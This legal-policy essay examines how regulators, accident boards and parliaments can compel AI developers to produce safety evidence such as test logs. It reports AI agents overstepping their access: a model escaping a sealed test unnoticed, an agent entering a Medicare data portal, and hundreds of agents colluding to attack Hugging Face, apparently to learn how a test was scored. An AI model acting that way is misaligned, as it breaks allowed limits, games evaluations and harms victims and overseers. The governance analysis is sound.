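Federal agencies already have a way to get documents from unwilling companies, and it works much the same for AI developers as for other companies. The agency sends a demand, and the company can comply, negotiate a narrower demand, or refuse. If it refuses, the agency normally has to ask a federal judge to order compliance. The company risks punishment for contempt only if it disobeys that order.

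Judges apply a lenient test to agency demands for information, which comes from the Supreme Court's 1950 decision in *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer-protection and competition agency, had ordered salt producers to stop fixing prices and later demanded detailed reports on how they were complying. The producers objected that the agency was fishing for evidence. The Court sided with the agency, holding that a judge should enforce a demand if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant. The agency doesn't need to show that anyone broke the law, because it may investigate simply to check that the law is being followed.

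The rule in *Morton Salt* suits safety evidence well because it doesn't require officials to say what is missing from a developer's summary, which they usually can't do if they have seen nothing else. A company can still argue that a demand is too burdensome, but in *FTC v. Texaco* (1977) a federal appeals court expected the company to show that compliance would seriously disrupt its business. Copying digital logs would rarely cause such disruption, although checking them for hazardous material might take skilled staff some time.

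A company may also claim that the law doesn't apply to it. In *Endicott Johnson Corp. v. Perkins* (1943), the Supreme Court held that the trial judge should have enforced a labour subpoena without first deciding whether the statute covered the plants in question. The investigation was meant to help the agency answer that question. An agency with an arguable claim to authority can usually get the documents before the question of coverage is settled, though one with no plausible claim would still lose.

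A judge usually rules before any punishment, so the developer gets the neutral ruling it lacks in Brussels. It can also keep refusing, without paying a fine, until the court case ends.

### The FTC's inquiry into AI laboratories

On 30 September 2026, an FTC official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was conducting an industry-wide inquiry that included Anthropic and OpenAI. The FTC has two main tools for such inquiries. A civil investigative demand, which resembles a subpoena, can require documents, written answers or testimony in an investigation of possible violations. An order for a special report lets the agency study an industry without suspecting any particular company. The FTC sent such orders to seven companies in September 2025, asking about companion chatbots.

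A company that objects to a civil investigative demand first petitions the FTC to narrow or withdraw it. If the FTC denies the petition and the company still refuses to comply, a judge decides the dispute under *Morton Salt*. A company that ignores an order for a special report can also face a daily penalty. Congress set the penalty at $100, and inflation adjustments have raised it to only a few hundred dollars, a negligible amount for a frontier developer.

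The FTC has no special authority over AI safety. It enforces a general ban on unfair or deceptive business practices, so its demands must relate to such a practice. If a developer told customers that it tests dangerous models in sealed environments, logs of an escape would be plainly relevant to whether the claim was true. The FTC could also try to argue that careless testing is unfair to the businesses a model breaks into. That theory is less familiar, but the agency wouldn't have to prove it to get the logs.

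Judges sometimes block the FTC's demands. In August 2025 a federal judge blocked one to Media Matters, a liberal group that monitors conservative media, finding at an early stage that it was probably retaliation for the group's speech. Anthropic could try a similar defence, citing the legal and political fight with the Defense Department that the Center for American Progress describes as beginning in February 2026. But it would need evidence that this fight had caused the FTC's demand, and an inquiry that also covers its competitors looks less like retaliation.

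### The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 comes closer than any other existing law to a general federal power to demand safety evidence. As the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models* explains, section 705 lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to enforce or administer the act. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI relied on the act to require regular reports from developers, including the results of their safety tests, but President Trump revoked the order in 2025. Wilful refusal is a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, which is small for a large company, or up to a year in prison, which would be a more serious threat to an executive.

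Lawyers disagree about how far section 705 reaches. The Institute for Law & AI considered the main public objections to Biden's order legally dubious. It did find the order unusual, because Biden asked for reports indefinitely and in peacetime, while the Commerce Department had mostly used the power for one-off surveys of defence-related industries. Ball and Frazier are more sceptical, seeing section 705 as a minor provision meant to help officials find weak points in supply chains. They conclude that forcing a company to disclose a model doesn't fit neatly anywhere in the act.

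They may disagree partly because they imagine the government demanding different things. Ball and Frazier accept that the power covers testimony and the inspection of "books, records and properties". Test logs are records, but a working model is harder to describe that way, since the government would want to run it and produce new evidence. Section 705 therefore looks more useful for obtaining logs than for gaining access to models, provided that officials can connect the logs to national defence. They probably could if the logs showed that a model was unexpectedly good at breaking into networks.

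Congress also has to renew the act periodically. The institute's memo gives September 2025 as the end of the previous term, though Ball and Frazier and De Mooy still discussed the act as available in 2026. Congress could weaken the power just by letting the act lapse.

### Trump v. Slaughter and independent agencies

A body that rules on secrecy claims should probably be independent of the president, who may be in a dispute with one developer while seeking another's support. Congress used to protect an agency's independence by having several commissioners run it and letting the president remove them only for serious failings. The FTC was the leading example.

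The Supreme Court ended that arrangement for the FTC in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026. President Trump had removed FTC commissioner Rebecca Slaughter without claiming the inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance that the agency's statute required. The Court held the requirement unconstitutional by six votes to three. As Fawbush explains in a summary for the legal website FindLaw, the majority reasoned that the FTC exercises executive power, so the president must be free to fire its commissioners at will. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent on which independent agencies had relied.

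The Court's reasoning would almost certainly apply to a new AI commission that sent demands to companies and took them to court. Gillian Metzger, a Columbia law professor quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), called the language on the president's power to remove subordinates "extraordinarily broad". Justice Sonia Sotomayor warned in dissent that the ruling would disrupt agencies that Congress had created to make decisions based on expertise instead of party. On the same day, according to the National Constitution Center, the Court ruled that Trump had wrongly fired a Federal Reserve governor without giving her a chance to answer his charges. That decision was narrow, and a body regulating AI developers has little in common with a central bank.

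The ruling may change less in practice than in law. The law firm Weil notes that the White House already had significant influence over what the FTC enforced, and much will depend on how future presidents behave. Two days after the ruling, the FTC's commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comment on a policy statement that would treat some state AI laws as overridden by federal rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). This matched the president's policy of challenging state AI laws, but the commissioners may have agreed with him anyway. The loss of protection matters most when commissioners disagree with the president, for instance when an agency wants the logs of a company whose chief executive is on good terms with the president.

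Congress can still limit the president's influence in other ways. It can require written reasons, set deadlines and let courts review decisions, as the FRONTIER Act does for emergency orders. It can also let state attorneys general enforce a federal law, since *Slaughter* concerns only the president's control of the federal executive. The FRONTIER Act gives them this role, but if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, the state's case must wait until the federal one ends. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore delay the state's case by filing a weak lawsuit and pursuing it slowly.

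### The withheld logs

If CAISI were the authority in the example, it would have the ten-page summary and no way to get more. Testing the model wouldn't show when staff read the alerts.

Because the escape injured nobody, California law might never require the developer to report it. The escape might appear in a quarterly summary of risks from internal use, but the developer would write that summary too.

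The FTC would have a much better chance, because it could demand the complete logs and the developer's three arguments would do little to stop it. Trade secrecy isn't normally a reason to withhold documents from the agency, which has a legal duty to protect them. The hazard argument might win special handling for the attack steps, such as review on a secure computer. The argument that AI law doesn't cover unreleased models would be irrelevant, because the FTC would be relying on consumer-protection law. It would need only a plausible link between the escape and an unfair or deceptive practice. Getting a judge to order compliance might take many months, but the agency would then receive the alert that sat unread for two days.

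American law has one advantage over EU law at the start of the dispute. Knowingly making a false statement to a federal agency about a matter within its jurisdiction is a crime, even in a letter the company sent voluntarily. If whoever wrote the summary knew about the earlier alert and hid it, prosecutors could act even if no agency had formally requested information. Prosecutors could not act if the writer had missed the alert, whereas the European Commission can fine a company for a careless answer to a formal question.

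The FRONTIER Act would suit the example best. It counts any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is injured. The developer would have 72 hours to report the incident and would have to state whether it involved internal use, so a model would not be exempt merely because it was not on the market. If the developer belonged to the largest class, the under secretary could then order an extra assessment, and the verification organisation could read the logs and interview the staff on duty. The penalty for withholding the logs from the organisation would be up to $1 million a day. A smaller developer would have no verification organisation, and its yearly auditor would check compliance with the company's own framework.

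Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, the first assessments might not begin until the middle of 2028. The under secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and developers would have a year from the first suitable licence to hire an organisation.

A competing bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of dangerous systems, with penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. It would not cover the model in the example, which was unreleased and escaped during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems offered to outsiders, and only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing".

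The newspaper could request the ten-page summary under the federal Freedom of Information Act and sue if the agency refused, but it would probably lose. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that the act's exemption for confidential commercial information covers material that a business keeps private and gives to the government under an assurance of privacy. The authority in the example had given that assurance. The newspaper could reply that an account of a break-in isn't commercial information, and a judge could read the summary privately before deciding.

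## Accident investigators and parliamentary inquiries

An independent accident investigator compels evidence such as a developer's logs to find out what caused an accident, whereas a regulator usually demands it to find out whether the developer broke the law. The investigator leaves punishment to other bodies and publishes its findings, usually with recommendations for preventing similar accidents.

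The best-known accident investigator is the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates air crashes and serious accidents on railways, roads, ships and pipelines. It doesn't regulate the companies involved, which in aviation is done by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

### How the NTSB gets its evidence

Federal law lets NTSB investigators enter an accident site, examine related records and equipment, and subpoena documents and witnesses. Like the FTC, the board needs a federal court to enforce a subpoena.

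The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) doesn't employ enough specialists to understand every engine and control system, so it admits companies as parties to the investigation. A party lends its engineers, who collect and check facts under an NTSB investigator. The board bars lawyers and insurers from this role and forbids parties to release investigative information without its approval. NTSB staff then write the analysis without the parties, although each party may submit its own proposed findings. The board's members vote on the probable cause and publish a report. They also open a public docket, which holds the factual reports and many of the documents behind them.

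The board is not allowed to publish cockpit voice recordings, but it can release a transcript of the parts that matter to the accident. Test logs that contain working attack steps could be handled in a similar way, with investigators reading the full logs and the public getting an edited version.

A federal statute bars anyone suing for damages from using the board's report as evidence. Under the board's regulations, this bar covers the report containing its conclusions but not the factual reports investigators write during the investigation, so a victim's lawyers can use the measurements in those. The statute does not protect the company's own records, which a plaintiff can demand through the usual court process.

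### Why the investigator doesn't punish

The argument for separating the body that investigates from the one that punishes rests on two claims. The first is that people disclose more when nobody will use the disclosure against them. The second is that finding the cause of an accident matters more than assigning blame, because the same fault may exist in other companies' products.

In aviation, pilots' willingness to report their own mistakes apparently depended on who read the reports as well as on the promise of immunity. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration promised limited immunity to pilots who reported their mistakes, but many didn't trust an agency that could take away their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports the following year. It removes the names and has received well over a million reports since.

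It is less certain that companies would respond as pilots do. The FAA can promise not to take a pilot's licence, which is the pilot's main fear, but a developer also fears lawsuits and lost customers, which no investigator can promise to prevent. An employee who fears prosecution may still be able to invoke the privilege against self-incrimination.

Cause and blame are also hard to separate when the cause is a decision. If a developer skipped a check to meet a launch date, any accurate account of the cause will show who was at fault. The NTSB responds that regulators and prosecutors can run their own inquiries. Those inquiries preserve some deterrence, but they also give the company a reason to be careful about what it tells investigators.

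### When the company helps to investigate

The party system lets the company under investigation help find the facts. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a RAND Corporation study for the NTSB, warned that parties often expect to be defendants in lawsuits over the same crash. Their engineers know the most about the product but also have the most reason to steer investigators away from certain questions. RAND advised the board to draw more on outside experts, such as those at universities and government laboratories.

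In 2024, a panel blew out of a Boeing aircraft during an Alaska Airlines flight. Two months later, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), told senators that Boeing had still not supplied the names of the workers on the team responsible for the plane's doors, or records of the work. Boeing then supplied the names and said it could find no such records. After Boeing discussed the investigation with reporters in June, the NTSB stopped sharing investigative information with the company and subpoenaed it to appear at a hearing. Withdrawing access is a useful sanction against a company that wants to know what investigators have found, but it can't recover missing records.

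Conflicts of interest would probably be worse in AI than in aviation. An air crash usually involves an airline, a manufacturer, a pilots' union and the FAA, and each has a reason to expose the others' omissions. When a model escapes from a test and hacks other organisations, the developer may be the only party that understands the logs. The hacked organisations could join the investigation, but they would know only what happened on their own systems. Rival developers would have the expertise to interpret the logs, but the developer would object to showing them anything.

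The United States has tried a similar body for software. The Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022, included officials and industry experts but had no subpoena power. In 2024 it published a severe report on a Chinese intrusion into Microsoft's email service. Microsoft cooperated, and admitted to the board that a public statement it had made about the likely cause was wrong. The board's questions led it to correct the statement four months later. The report shows that a body without compulsory powers can get damaging facts from a large company, at least when the company's customers include the government. The department dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were investigating another intrusion.

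### Transocean and the Chemical Safety Board

The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) resembles the NTSB but investigates chemical accidents at industrial sites. It can issue subpoenas but can't fine anyone, and the law bars plaintiffs from using its conclusions in damages suits. The argument for separating investigation from punishment implies that companies should be fairly willing to cooperate with it.

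Transocean owned the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico that exploded on 20 April 2010, killing 11 people. When the US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) subpoenaed documents and written answers, Transocean withheld material, arguing that the board had no authority over the accident. The CSB's statute covers releases from a "stationary source", and Transocean argued that a floating rig was a vessel. It also cited a clause that bars the board from investigating marine oil spills that the National Transportation Safety Board is authorized to investigate.

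In 2011 the government asked a federal court in Houston to enforce the subpoenas, and the court did so in 2013. Transocean appealed, but in September 2014 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for the CSB in *United States v. Transocean Deepwater Drilling*. It held that the rig counted as stationary while it stayed in place over the well, and that the exclusion for oil spills didn't stop the board from investigating the release of gas and the explosion.

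By then more than four years had passed since the accident. The CSB had published the first two volumes of its report that June, and it finished the last two in April 2016. A presidential commission with no subpoena power had published its report in January 2011. The commission didn't need to win a court case before finishing, but it had to work without whatever companies and witnesses chose to withhold.

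The legal protection covered the CSB's conclusions but not Transocean's documents, so the company still had good reason to resist. In January 2013 it agreed to pay the US government $1.4 billion in criminal and civil penalties. A company facing penalties that large has little to gain from helping another investigator, even one that can't punish it.

The judges in Transocean's case analysed the statute's coverage at length before enforcing the subpoenas, unlike the Supreme Court in *Endicott Johnson*. A legislature that creates an AI accident investigator could shorten disputes over coverage by basing the investigator's authority on the type of event, such as a model gaining unauthorised access to a system, regardless of the model's type or place on the market.

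### The power to summon

Like an accident investigation, a parliamentary inquiry ends in a public report and usually punishes nobody, but politicians run it. Many parliaments can order witnesses to appear and produce documents. Under Australia's Parliamentary Privileges Act 1987, either house can punish contempt with up to six months in prison, or a fine of up to A$5,000 for a person and A$25,000 for a company. The act also restricts how courts may use what a witness tells a committee, which gives witnesses some of the protection that an accident investigator's report gives companies.

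Committees can hear evidence in private if a witness has good reason to ask, and disclosing that evidence without permission is an offence. But the committee or its house can later decide to publish it, so a developer can't be sure it will stay secret.

A parliamentary summons is of little use against someone who stays abroad. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, refused to appear before a committee of Britain's House of Commons and stayed in the United States. In November 2018 the same committee learned that Ted Kramer, an American software entrepreneur, was in London with internal Facebook documents that his company had obtained in a Californian lawsuit. The House sent an official to his hotel with an order to hand them over, and the committee published many of them in December, although a Californian judge had sealed them.

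British MPs relied on invitations to question AI companies in 2026. UK Parliament's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) proposed asking whether companies should decide for themselves which models need independent testing. The witness list in UK Parliament's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) named policy executives from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, and a senior director from Google DeepMind. Such witnesses can explain a company's position but are unlikely to know what its monitoring software recorded at a particular time. In Washington, members of a Senate subcommittee also began by requesting information, sending letters about the Hugging Face break-in to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to Law360's *OpenAI Faces Senate Probe Into Hugging Face Breach*.

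### Australia and the Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent gained access to non-public data on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI says the agent took no patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the company's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of its agents' past runs. OpenAI told the government on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.

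Two parliamentary inquiries then took an interest. A Senate inquiry led by the Greens, a minor party, wrote to Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking them to appear in Canberra on 1 October. Neither came. *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia’s Senate inquiry on AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that both companies said the invitation had arrived too late and that Anthropic asked for another date. The inquiry's chair, Sarah Hanson-Young, complained that the matter could not all be handled "behind closed doors".

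OpenAI instead sent its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, to a separate joint committee of both houses on 6 October, where he apologised and answered questions in public. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. He said OpenAI had waited to contact anyone because it wanted to understand more of the facts first. If so, fear of punishment wasn't the main reason for the delay, and a promise of immunity might not have shortened it. A reporting deadline would have shortened the delay, and Kwon said OpenAI would support one.

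The committee could do little to check what the companies told it. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said a review of "hundreds of millions of transcripts" had found no similar breach in Australia. OpenAI was using its own models to search about 50 petabytes of data, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day. The committee's twelve members and their staff could not repeat either search. The maximum fine for a company in contempt of the Australian parliament is less than the hourly cost of OpenAI's search.

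The most detailed records came from the government. On 23 November, after a request from Senator Fatima Payman, a minister tabled almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. They show that OpenAI's emailed notice went unread for almost 36 hours and that the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the notice arrived. OpenAI had offered "supporting evidence" in the notice, but the tabled correspondence documents how officials reacted and can't replace the logs of the agent's actions.

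The government also ran its own rapid review and accepted all 18 recommendations, but published neither the findings nor the report, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the joint committee's letter of early advice to the prime minister. When most members of an inquiry belong to the major parties, they may find it awkward to embarrass the government, particularly if officials were also slow to act.

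Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) reports that the joint committee's final report recommended placing independent evaluators inside AI companies with "employee-like access". The committee also proposed that regulators should not be able to penalise a company using incident information that the law had forced it to give certain authorities. Regulators could still investigate independently and penalise what they found. Like accident investigation, the proposal offers protection in exchange for information, but it does not create a separate investigator. The government's review had suggested a new crime for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent harm by their models, according to Știrile ProTV's *Premierul Australiei vrea sancțiuni penale pentru companiile de IA care încalcă regulile*. The two ideas can coexist, but a company's lawyers would want to know exactly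 where the protection ended before the company reported anything in detail.

### Investigators whom the developer lets in

After the July break-in at Hugging Face, two American non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, examined what OpenAI's agents had done. METR measures what AI models can do, and Redwood Research studies how to control models that may not be trustworthy. Both published their reports on 26 August, the same day OpenAI published its own.

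In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), METR reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. It concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test was scored. Hugging Face had reconstructed the agents' actions on its own systems, but studying their reasoning and their messages to each other required evidence that OpenAI held.

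This was more technical detail than the Australian committee got in public, and it arrived within seven weeks of the attack. In November, the European Commission was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. Investigators who already understand AI agents and have the company's voluntary cooperation can work faster than the CSB could against Transocean.

But METR and Redwood had no legal right to OpenAI's records. They could not put staff under oath or ask a judge to order the release of a file the company withheld, and they had to negotiate with OpenAI over any limits on what they could read or publish. An outside investigator can report honestly on everything it sees and still miss a record that nobody mentions. OpenAI also had strong reasons to cooperate, because the attack was already public and the victim had its own evidence. A developer whose model had escaped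 without anyone noticing would have less reason to invite investigators.

### The withheld logs

The NTSB would have no authority over the developer in the example, since nothing happened on a road, a ship or an aircraft. If a legislature created a similar board for AI accidents, that board could subpoena the full logs and interview the people who were on duty. The developer could not withhold the logs as trade secrets, though the board would have reason to handle them carefully. It could treat the hazardous passages as the NTSB treats cockpit recordings.

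The developer would probably rely on its third argument, that the law doesn't cover unreleased models. If the board's statute referred to models on the market, the dispute could take as long as Transocean's, and the developer might have replaced the model several times before a court ruled. If the statute covered any unauthorised access by a model, the argument would fail quickly.

Interviews would be particularly useful for investigating the alert that sat unread for two days. The logs would show when the monitoring software raised it, and the staff could explain why nobody opened it. Perhaps the software produced hundreds of false alarms a day, which developers using similar software would need to know. An employee might admit that more readily to a board that can't fine the company. The board would also have to make sure that none of the engineers the developer lent to the investigation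 had written the ten-page summary.

A parliamentary committee could summon the developer's local staff, but the logs and the people who understood them might be in California. The committee could offer to read the logs in private, but the developer could decline with little risk. The committee would then be unable to check a spokesperson's repeated claim that staff stopped the model within an hour of the first alert.

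The newspaper would have a better chance of getting the summary through either body than the authority's refusal suggests. An accident board would probably place much of the factual record in its public docket, though perhaps a year or more after the escape. A parliament could act sooner by ordering the responsible minister to table the summary, which is roughly how the Medicare emails became public. Ministers can resist such orders by claiming that release would harm the public interest, and a government with a majority can usually block them.

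## Reasons for withholding evidence, and how each is tested

A minister who resists a parliamentary order and a developer that refuses a regulator both have to give a reason. Besides arguing that the law doesn't cover its model, a developer can give six main reasons. Most of them are better arguments against publishing evidence than against producing it confidentially.

| Reason | Who has to justify it | Effect on confidential production | Effect on publication |
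|---|---|---|---|
| Trade secrets | The company | Rarely blocks it | Often blocks particular passages |
| Danger to others | Whoever refuses release | Changes how officials handle the evidence | Often blocks particular passages |
| Free speech (United States) | The government, once a law compels speech | Little effect on existing records | Protects opinions more than facts |
| Self-incrimination | The company | In the EU, blocks questions that demand a confession | Little effect |
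| Legal privilege | The company | Blocks lawyers' advice but not the facts | The same |
| State secrecy | The government | Can block it | Can block it |

### Trade secrets

A developer may spend months building a test that gets a model to show its full abilities, and a competitor who read the test could copy it at a fraction of the cost. The raw logs may be even more valuable, because a competitor could train its own model on the outputs they contain.

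Under the traditional American definition, a trade secret is a formula, pattern, device or compilation of information that a business uses and that gives it an advantage over competitors who don't know it. Information generally known in the industry doesn't count, and a company loses protection if it discloses the information to people who have no duty to keep it confidential. The EU's Trade Secrets Directive similarly requires that the information be secret and valuable because it is secret, and that the company take reasonable steps to protect it. Embarrassment alone doesn't make a bad safety result a trade secret, but a developer could argue that a failed experiment shows competitors what to avoid.

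Trade secrecy is rarely a good reason to withhold evidence from a regulator. The EU Trade Secrets Directive leaves in place any law that requires companies to give trade secrets to public authorities. The AI Act requires officials to protect the documentation they obtain, "including trade secrets", so its drafters evidently expected developers to disclose them. Most disputes are therefore about what officials may do with trade secrets after receiving them.

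### When publication takes a company's property

American pesticide makers can't sell a product until they register it with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which requires them to submit test data. The EPA had argued that only formulas and manufacturing processes were trade secrets, but courts disagreed, which kept much of the data from the public. In 1978 Congress changed the law so that the agency could release most of it anyway. Monsanto sued. It had spent more than $23.6 million on health, safety and environmental data by the early 1980s, and it argued that the government was taking its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids.

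In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co* (1984), the justices agreed that a trade secret can be property and that publication destroys it, because its value lies in competitors not having it. But they held that Monsanto's right to compensation depended on what the government had promised when the company submitted the data:

- **Before October 1972:** the law made no promise of secrecy, so publication would not be a taking.
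- **October 1972 to September 1978:** the law promised to protect data that companies had marked as trade secrets, so publication could be a taking.
- **From October 1978:** the law told companies in advance what the EPA could release, so they had no reasonable expectation of secrecy beyond that.

Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed about the oldest data. She thought publishing it would also be a taking, and she distinguished publication from the agency's internal use of it.

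The Court would not block publication even where it was a taking, because Monsanto could claim compensation afterwards. A government that wants to publish safety evidence should therefore say so before developers submit any. If an official promises secrecy to get a document quickly, the government may later have to choose between withholding it and paying a large sum in compensation.

It is less clear how the ruling applies to AI. Monsanto received permission to sell a pesticide in exchange for its data, whereas American developers generally don't need permission to release a model. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to raisin growers, because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants. It also distinguished raisins from hazardous products. A developer would argue that releasing a model, like selling raisins,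 is not a special government benefit, and the government would respond that models are hazardous, as pesticides are.

The government could lose even if a court accepted that the product was hazardous. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to file the ingredients of each brand, which the state could publish. The companies had guarded their recipes closely, and the state offered them little protection in return for disclosing them.

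Congress's compromise for pesticides may be useful to legislators working on AI. Most requesters can get health and safety data, but representatives of foreign or multinational pesticide companies need the submitter's consent. Manufacturing processes stay secret unless the EPA finds disclosure necessary to protect against an unreasonable risk to health or the environment.

### A drug company that had to show harm

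The leading European case concerns Translarna, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy made by PTC Therapeutics. In July 2015 another pharmaceutical company asked the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses drugs for the EU, for the report on the main clinical study behind Translarna's approval. PTC wanted the whole report kept secret and refused to suggest redactions. In November the agency decided to release the report after removing batch numbers, the method for measuring the drug's concentration and references to talks with the American regulator.

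In *PTC Therapeutics International Ltd v European Medicines Agency* (2018), PTC argued that releasing its study report would give competitors a "road map" to approval for a similar drug. The General Court found that PTC had not shown anything new in its methods, since the study followed official guidelines and used techniques widely available to scientists. PTC also claimed that the report as a whole was worth more than the sum of its parts, which the court found too vague. The court also held that the work of redacting a long document did not justify withholding all of it.

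The Court of Justice dismissed PTC's appeal in January 2020, almost four and a half years after the request. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Court confirms the right of access to documents* (2020), a company that objects to release must explain how disclosure would cause concrete and reasonably foreseeable harm to its commercial interests. The company must explain this before the agency decides, because judges review the decision on the information the agency had at the time. An authority that wants to refuse a request must give the same kind of explanation.

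*Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*, by the think tank cep, criticizes the court for acknowledging the risk of misuse but doing too little about it. The General Court had partly answered this by noting that competitors cannot rely on a company's trial data to get their own drug approved during a period of exclusivity. *Court of Justice of European Union Confirms General Court's Judgments* (2020), by the law firm VBB, adds that companies can still keep know-how and personal data confidential.

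The ruling is less helpful to someone who wants documents from an open investigation. The General Court observed that the earlier cases accepting a general presumption of non-disclosure all involved files from ongoing proceedings, whereas the agency had already approved Translarna. But the Court of Justice confirmed that an authority may examine the particular document even if a presumption is available, so the European Commission could have examined X's risk assessment passage by passage.

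### How far model evaluations resemble clinical studies

Like a clinical study report, a report on a model's dangerous capabilities gives the results of a company's tests of its own product. The tests often use methods that other researchers know, and officials use the results to judge whether the product is safe. A developer that ran a public test suite and wanted to withhold the whole report would face the same difficulty as PTC.

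But patents and a period of exclusivity protect a drug company after disclosure. An AI developer has much weaker protection if a competitor learns a useful testing or training method, so the General Court's reassurance about misuse is less convincing for AI.

Publication can also spoil a test of a model, because future models may train on the published questions and then score well without the ability the test was meant to measure. Drug trials don't have this problem, since publishing one doesn't change how the next patient responds to the drug. The risk of spoiling a test is a good reason to keep some questions secret, which serves the public as well as the company, but it doesn't justify hiding the scores.

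The comparison is weakest for raw logs. Translarna's report didn't describe how PTC made the drug, but a log can contain both a safety finding and clues about how the developer built the model, sometimes on the same line. Reviewing a log passage by passage would take far longer. Under *PTC*, the developer couldn't refuse release for that reason alone, though an authority with a small staff might want to accept it.

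### Danger to others

The log of a successful break-in shows how to repeat it. If other people still run the vulnerable software, publishing the log helps criminals immediately and cannot be undone. Publishing results from tests on biological weapons could do more harm. Withholding such evidence protects the public as well as the company, so officials may accept a security objection more readily than a claim about profits. This gives developers a reason to overuse it.

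The danger of releasing information doesn't by itself create a legal exemption from disclosure. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), a resident of Washington State asked for maps and data showing the effects of a possible explosion at a naval base. The Navy withheld them under an exemption for internal personnel rules. The Supreme Court accepted that the Navy had a strong interest in security but held that the exemption covered only matters such as hiring and pay. Congress then wrote a new exemption for certain military infrastructure. A legislature that wants officials to withhold hazardous AI evidence should likewise write an explicit exemption for it.

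The EU's access law already has an exception for public security, and officials who rely on it don't have to weigh the public interest in disclosure. EU judges also give them wide discretion in applying it. An authority that refused to publish attack steps would probably win in court, but it would need another reason to withhold harmless parts of the same document.

When a regulator requests evidence, the danger of disclosing it mainly gives the developer an argument about how it should be handled. The AI Act requires officials to request only strictly necessary data and to protect it with adequate cybersecurity. A developer could use those rules to argue that the AI Office should first read the monitoring alerts and ask for the attack steps only if it needs them. It would be harder to argue that officials should never see the steps.

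Redaction works well when the dangerous passages are separate from the informative ones, but it fails when someone needs to see an attack to judge whether it would have worked. The public also can't tell whether a redaction hides an attack step or an embarrassing mistake, so an independent specialist should compare the redacted and full versions. Some redactions could expire. Security researchers often give a software maker about 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing it, and an authority could review its redactions on a similar schedule.

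A summary can describe what a model achieved without explaining how, but readers have to rely on whoever wrote it. A summary by an investigator who has read the originals is therefore much more useful than one by the company under investigation.

In a secure reading room, approved people can read the originals but not take copies. This works for a hundred-page report, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face exchanged so many messages and files that an investigator would need software to search and compare them. A reading room for AI logs therefore needs powerful computers, as well as staff who can check what visitors take away. Even with those checks, a visitor could remember how to carry out a simple attack.

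### Laws that compel speech

American developers can also object under the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech as well as to restrict it. If a law requires a developer to publish its views on catastrophic risk, the developer may argue that the state is forcing it into a political argument in which it will be criticized whatever it writes.

Courts choose among three tests for such laws:

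- **Strict scrutiny:** the government must show a compelling interest and a law narrowly tailored to it. Few laws survive.
- **Intermediate scrutiny:** the law must directly advance a substantial interest and be no more extensive than necessary. This is the usual test for commercial speech, and lawyers call it *Central Hudson* after a 1980 case.
- ***Zauderer*:** the government can require purely factual and uncontroversial commercial disclosures if they are reasonably related to a legitimate aim and not unduly burdensome.

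The lenient third test comes from *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985). An Ohio lawyer had advertised that clients would owe no legal fees if they lost, without mentioning that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that the state could require him to disclose the possible court costs.

California relied on *Zauderer* to defend a law requiring large social media platforms to report to the state attorney general twice a year. The reports had to cover whether and how each platform defined hate speech, disinformation and four other kinds of content, and include statistics on what users and moderators had flagged. Penalties reached $15,000 per violation per day. A trial judge accepted that the required disclosures were facts about existing policies.

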